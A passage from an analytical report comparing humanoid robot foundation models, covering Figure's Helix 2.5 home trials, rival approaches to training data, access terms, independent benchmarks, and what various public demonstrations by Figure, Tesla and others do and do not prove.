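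### Is 56% a beginning or a limit?

Tony Zhao, a competitor who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics and was a main developer of ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation system, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Helix 2.5 failed 183 times in 420, and a home may contain fragile objects, children and pets. Sunday reports that its own model folded 778 of 785 items of clothing (99.1%). As 极客公园 points out, the two rates are not comparable, because one of Figure's trials required four towels in a row. This accounts for only part of the difference, since four successes in a row at 99.1% each would happen about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The rest could come from differences in the robots, fabrics or test sites.

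Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rate but took the number as proof that imitation learning does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

That definition combines two problems. A robot may fail in an unfamiliar home because the home is unfamiliar, or because it would have failed anywhere. Figure could separate the two by running the same model in places where it had collected training data, but it has not reported such a test. Helix 02's similar success rate at a familiar site suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the tasks. If so, the skills carry over to new homes fairly well but were not reliable to begin with, which makes Zhao's objection the more serious one.

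极客公园 links the demand for more than imitation to GPT-6, which can attempt an unfamiliar task, check the result and change its approach. A conventional VLA may repeat the movement that failed, but when a grasp or fold went wrong, robots running Helix 2.5 sometimes backed away, changed their stance or walked round the bed to try from the other side.

Figure expects more data and computing power to raise the success rate. "We are largely constrained by data and compute", Adcock said, as quoted in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). He made the remark on the occasion of an initial $3.5 billion computing deal with the cloud company Nscale, under which the first chips arrive in the second half of 2027. The home test gives some support to Figure's expectation, since pretraining made a large difference and the prediction error was still falling at the largest dataset. But the benefit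 of further data depends on why the remaining trials failed. More video should help if the robot drops a towel because it has seen too few kinds of towel, but may help much less if it misjudges the force of its grip, because a camera does not record force.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics considers the reliance on more training data fundamentally flawed. It also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related argument, that methods which succeeded with language do not work for robots. In November Adcock told Figure's staff about a newer model trained on Index and called it "baby AGI". Koetsier's summary of the announcement contains no success rate, so the September test is still the best evidence for Figure's approach.

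### What the rivals train on

Physical Intelligence also relies on varied training data, but gets much of it from robots. The company trained the first π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot set-ups. It tested π0.5 on wheeled robots doing housework, but recordings of such robots made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including other types of robot and the web.

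To find out which data sources mattered, Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5 without some of them. Removing either the recordings of stationary arms in many homes or those of other robots in laboratories made the model clearly worse at household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and removing both made it worse still. Removing the web data made no clear difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing the next subtask. The robot also got worse at choosing subtasks without the recordings of people coaching it aloud, although these were only about a tenth of the relevant examples.

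If knowledge from the web mainly helps a robot identify unfamiliar things and decide what to do next, Figure's test of three fixed chores would show little of what Helix 2.5 lost by starting without a VLM.

Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance in new homes improved as the number increased, and with 104 places it roughly matched that of a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. Comparing against that model shows how much of the remaining failure comes from unfamiliar surroundings, and Figure's experiment lacks this control. The company later used π0.7 to show transfer between robot bodies, with a robot folding laundry even though the training data contained no examples of that robot doing so.

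Google DeepMind has depended more heavily on teleoperation. For the first Gemini Robotics, it spent a year recording thousands of hours of demonstrations on ALOHA 2, a pair of arms mounted at a table. Gemini Robotics 1.5 added data from a second two-armed robot and from Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Some tasks that DeepMind had recorded on only one of the three robots then worked on the others, though the model had already trained on other tasks on those robots. If this kind of transfer were dependable, a developer could record a chore on whichever robot is cheapest to operate. According to *Media Monitor*, however, such systems, including Gemini Robotics on ALOHA 2, can do complex tasks from their training data but are very likely to fail outside it.

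Nvidia generates much of its training data by computer. It trained GR00T N1 on web and human video, synthetic data, and a smaller amount of real robot data. Because the human video contained no motor commands, Nvidia trained a network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, and used that code in place of the commands. It produced 780,000 simulated demonstrations, equivalent to 6,500 hours, in 11 hours. It also used a video generator to expand 88 hours of teleoperation data into 827 hours.

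At the launch, Nvidia reported a 40% improvement from combining synthetic and real data. A narrower test is more informative because it isolates the effect of one data source on a physical robot. In that test, adding generated video to a small set of real demonstrations raised a humanoid's success rate by an average of 5.8 percentage points, a useful gain for data that needs no extra operators. Figure's test showed a much larger gain of 48 points, but the two are not directly comparable because Nvidia's model was already pretrained and Figure's baseline was not.

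Tesla has published little about how it trains Optimus. Press reports in 2025 said it was moving away from teleoperation and motion-capture suits, which record a wearer's movements, towards video of workers doing tasks. That would bring Tesla close to Figure's approach. Tesla's cars can supply hundreds of years of driving data every day, and the company argues that a large fleet of robots might eventually do the same for physical work.

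Tesla can't collect training data from Optimus as easily as it does from its cars. A car records the driver's steering and pedal movements along with the video, so ordinary driving produces complete demonstrations at no extra cost. Optimus has no equivalent supply of human operators. A fleet of robots working on their own would mostly record their own attempts. Those recordings could help Tesla correct mistakes and improve existing skills, but people would still have to demonstrate many of the skills the robots lack.

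## Public access, demonstrations and outside tests

Figure supplied every success rate given so far for Helix, because nobody outside the company can run the model independently. In *Introducing Figure 03*, the announcement of its current robot, Figure describes Helix as "proprietary", and it has released no weights, code or training data. Only customers for Figure's robots, such as BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands, can use Helix. Consumers cannot get the robots yet. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Adcock says Figure will offer them for homes only once it has proved them safe and reliable, and customers would probably lease them.

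The other developers range from free downloads to no access at all:

| Developer | What outsiders can get | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Robots running Helix, for selected customers | Proprietary |
| Physical Intelligence | Code and weights of π0 and π0.5; newer models as an online service | Apache 2.0 for the code, with Google's Gemma terms also covering the weights; waiting list for the service |
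| Nvidia | Code and weights of the GR00T N1 series, and part of the training data | Apache 2.0 for the code, a separate licence for the weights |
| Google DeepMind | The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER, as an online service; the VLA for selected partners | No downloadable weights |
| Tesla | Nothing to order or download | None offered |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the code, but the weights can carry further conditions. The π0 and π0.5 weights derive from Google's PaliGemma, so Google's list of prohibited uses also applies to them. A company that wants to build a product on GR00T needs to check the licence for the particular version of the weights as well as the code's licence.

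Physical Intelligence opened a beta of its online service, the Pi API, on 13 October 2026. Customers upload their recordings, and Physical Intelligence adapts a model to them on its own computers. One early user, Almond, spent four days on this before its two-armed robot could remove burrs from spacers used in the robot's own assembly. The service suits companies without machine-learning staff, but it suits researchers less well because they cannot inspect the model and Physical Intelligence can replace it between experiments.

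Google lets outsiders test how well its planner, Gemini Robotics-ER, locates objects or orders the steps of a job, but only partners can test how well its VLA moves a hand.

### What open weights make possible

A university group can download π0.5 and GR00T, train both on the same recordings and run them on the same robot. Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Southern California, did this in *Ψ0*. They compared seven existing models with their own, Ψ0, on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. The eight tasks included pouring water, pushing a cart and pulling the tray out of a can of crisps, and most lasted more than a minute.

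The team recorded 80 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, trained every model on them, and gave each model ten trials per task. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed all of the task's three to five subtasks. When a robot failed a subtask, the evaluator could help it past that point to see how it handled the rest. The team also scored each subtask separately.

Ψ0 came first, and Wei and colleagues report that its average success rate was at least 40% higher than that of the runner-up, GR00T N1.6. π0.5 finished lower. But developers know their own model best, and both rivals were at a disadvantage. The released π0.5 could output at most 30 values per step and the G1 needed 36, so the team had to enlarge the model's output layers. GR00T ran with its default training settings, and it paused between action chunks because Nvidia had not published the code for running it continuously.

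The pauses probably explain little of the gap, since on one task Ψ0 succeeded nine times out of ten both with and without continuous running. One author works at Nvidia, so the team had no obvious motive to make GR00T look bad. The result is reasonable evidence that Ψ0's training recipe suits this humanoid. The comparison did not include π0.7 or GR00T 2, so it cannot be used to rank the companies' current models.

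Wei and colleagues also ran a comparison that Figure's home test lacked. They started with an ordinary VLM and measured the effect of training it on human video. When the task was to pack two toys and lift the box, the model succeeded in 2 of 10 trials without the video and 6 of 10 after training on about 829 hours of it. On two other tasks, the success rate rose from 0% to 30%. The samples are small, but the model improved on all three tasks.

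That gives Figure's strategy limited outside support. The researchers' video came with tracked hand and upper-body positions, which an ordinary phone recording lacks, and Ψ0, unlike Helix 2.5, started from a VLM.

In zero-shot tests on long tasks, Ψ0 succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials with new objects, 2 of 10 with new backgrounds and 2 of 10 with objects in new positions. Figure's 56% in new homes is higher, but the robots and tasks were different.

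Shared benchmarks can let outsiders judge a model instead of its developer. In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities run two models on the same type of robot arm without knowing which is which, then record which did better. Figure could enter a test like this without publishing Helix's weights, by lending the evaluators robots or running the model for them as a service. It has not done so, and according to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody has independently tested any of its home demonstrations.

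### Safety evaluations

Google DeepMind has published a safety benchmark called ASIMOV, which tests whether a model can identify instructions or situations that could hurt someone. Some of its questions draw on hospital injury records. Other developers can use the benchmark, but it tests only judgement. A robot may spill boiling water even if its model correctly identifies the danger, so a home robot also needs physical tests of force, speed and stopping.

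Figure's announcement of Helix 02 contains no safety measurements. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure disputes the allegation, and no court has tested it at trial.

### The public record

Most of what the public knows about these robots comes from demonstrations, which vary greatly in how much they can prove. An edited video shows that the robot did something at least once. A continuous run also shows how long the robot kept going, and a customer deployment shows that a customer had a use for it. Only a trial that counts both successes and failures gives a success rate.

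| Demonstration | Kind of evidence | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 in a kitchen (January 2026) | Continuous run, on video | Figure |
| Helix 02 sorting packages (May 2026) | Continuous run, livestreamed | Figure |
| Figure 02 at BMW (2025) | Customer deployment | Figure, in BMW's plant |
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes (September 2026) | Measured trial | Figure |
| π0.7 folding laundry on an arm with no folding examples (April 2026) | Measured trial | Physical Intelligence |
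| Pi API partners (October 2026) | Customer deployments and early trials, in edited videos | Physical Intelligence and partners |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 on the Apollo humanoid (2025) | Measured trial | Google DeepMind |
| GR00T N1 on 1X's NEO humanoid (2025) | Edited video | Nvidia and 1X |
| π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on the Unitree G1 (2026) | Measured trial | University researchers |
| Optimus at Tesla's event (October 2024) | Staged event, largely teleoperated | Tesla |
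| Optimus in London (December 2026) | Staged event | Tesla |

In the kitchen run, a robot unloaded a dishwasher, stacked the dishes in cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it. The job took four minutes and, by Figure's count, 61 actions, with no resets, human help or teleoperation. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

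A long sequence is better evidence than a short one, because the chances of failure accumulate. If every action had an independent 95% chance of success, including any recovery from a slip, the robot would complete all 61 in only about one of every 23 attempts. To finish half its attempts, it would need a success rate of nearly 99% per action. Figure does not say how many attempts it made. Either the robot was quite reliable in that kitchen or the company filmed many attempts and published a good one.

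Figure broadcast the package run live, which makes the results harder to attribute to selected footage. According to goargulaainews.web.app (2026), which summarises a Business Insider article, robots at Figure's San Jose headquarters had sorted more than 30,000 packages by the 24-hour mark, an average of one every 2.9 seconds. The pace was similar in an earlier livestream, in which robots sorted over 22,000 packages in more than 17 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*.

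Figure counted recoveries as part of normal operation. Glitchwire quoted Adcock as saying that Helix triggers an automatic reset when a robot gets stuck or meets a situation too unlike its training. A robot with a fault walks off for maintenance and another takes its place. The 24 hours are therefore the running time of a sorting station, and no single robot had to last that long. This may be acceptable in a warehouse that has spare robots.

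The package count does not measure accuracy, and the outside experts in the Business Insider article noticed pauses and occasional errors. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, said the robots were still far from fully autonomous logistics workers. The run is good evidence of endurance at one repetitive job in a building that Figure controls.

### The BMW deployment

Figure's longest test outside its own premises took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and led to its best-documented dispute. In February 2025, Adcock wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at any given time, practising outside production hours. The work moved to live production around the end of March, still with only one robot. Its only job was to take metal parts out of a container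 with both hands and place them on a fixture, where other machines welded them.

BMW did not say whether the plant had one Figure robot or several taking turns, so "fleet" might have been defensible as a count of machines. "End-to-end operations" overstated the work, which was loading one fixture.

The deployment lasted about eleven months. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded, or about 72 parts an hour. The running time averages roughly 26 hours a week, about what one robot could do part-time. This fits BMW's description much better than Adcock's.

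Even so, this was real work in a factory where other machines depended on the parts arriving correctly. It provides little evidence about Helix 2.5, because the robot was the older Figure 02 and the job was the same every time. Household work varies far more. When TIME magazine visited in 2025 to see the newly finished Figure 03, the robot kept dropping laundry, according to eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?*.

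### What the rivals have shown

Physical Intelligence used laundry to test π0.7 on a new combination of task and robot arm, while Figure used its home trials to test its robots in new places. Success in one kind of test does not imply success in the other.

Physical Intelligence's partners have taken its models into more varied settings than any Figure customer has reported. In a commercial deployment in Utah, an autonomous wheel loader from a company called Actor loads material into a dump truck with no operator inside the loader. Other partners work in cooking and dairy farming. The loader is a strong demonstration of cross-embodiment use, since it has little in common with a pair of robot arms. But Physical Intelligence gives no hours or success rates with the videos, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than the BMW totals.

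Google DeepMind's main evidence on humanoids is that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred tasks to Apollo. Nvidia makes no humanoid and relies on partners. When it launched GR00T N1, it showed 1X's NEO tidying a home with a version of the model trained further for that job. The Unitree trials are better evidence of GR00T's reliability, because a team with a competing model ran them and counted the failures.

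Tesla's record is the weakest of the five, partly because of how it has presented Optimus. At an event in October 2024, the robots danced, served guests and talked with them. Reporters later found that people had controlled many of these actions remotely, according to *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した* from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese catalogue of public controversies. An Nvidia executive defended the display by saying that teleoperating a humanoid well is itself an achievement. It is an achievement for the hardware, but it doesn't show whether Tesla's network can choose the movements.

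### The apple and the table

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the same complaint about his competitors. On an earnings call in July 2026, he dismissed popular humanoid videos as scripted or remote-controlled and said Optimus would be the first robot capable of general tasks, IT之家 (2026) reported in *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本*. At the TomorrowX summit on 18 November, he called most humanoid demonstrations staged, saying that a robot might pick up an apple from a table but would fail if the table were moved.

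Adcock replied on 23 November with a 41-second clip. A Figure 03 picks up an apple and puts it back, a person moves the table with the apple on it, and the robot walks over and picks up the apple again when asked. Adcock called this "zero shot and fully autonomous", meaning that Figure had not trained the robot for this scenario. The robot could still have practised with apples, or in that room.

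If the robot acted autonomously, the clip disproves the simplest version of Musk's charge. A machine replaying a fixed movement would have reached for the place where the apple used to be. But any model that works from current camera images should cope with a table that moves between two commands, because it starts the second attempt with new images. Müller, in *Figure AI*, points out that Musk did not specify whether the robot would already be moving when the table shifted. Moving the table during a reach would be a harder test, since the robot would have to abandon a movement it had begun.

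The apple clip doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. A robot that managed the task only one time in five would still have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89). Viewers also can't rule out a teleoperator from the picture alone. A live session in which an outsider chose the object and moved the table at will, with every attempt counted, would be more convincing. Figure's trials in 30 homes are better evidence than the clip because they include the failures.

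Musk also promised an authentic Optimus demonstration within one or two months, but Tesla had not delivered it by 6 December. Early that month, he unveiled "Groktimus", a system that combines Tesla's vision technology with the AI model Grok. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes it as controlling a computer in real time. The live demonstration showed it playing a game on a screen, which does not test whether a robot can find and grasp an apple.

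At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Two days later, an Optimus appeared at Battersea Power Station in London. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) describes a staged display in which the robot waved and handled objects on a table, but does not establish whether it acted autonomously. Musk's two-month period ends in mid-January 2027.
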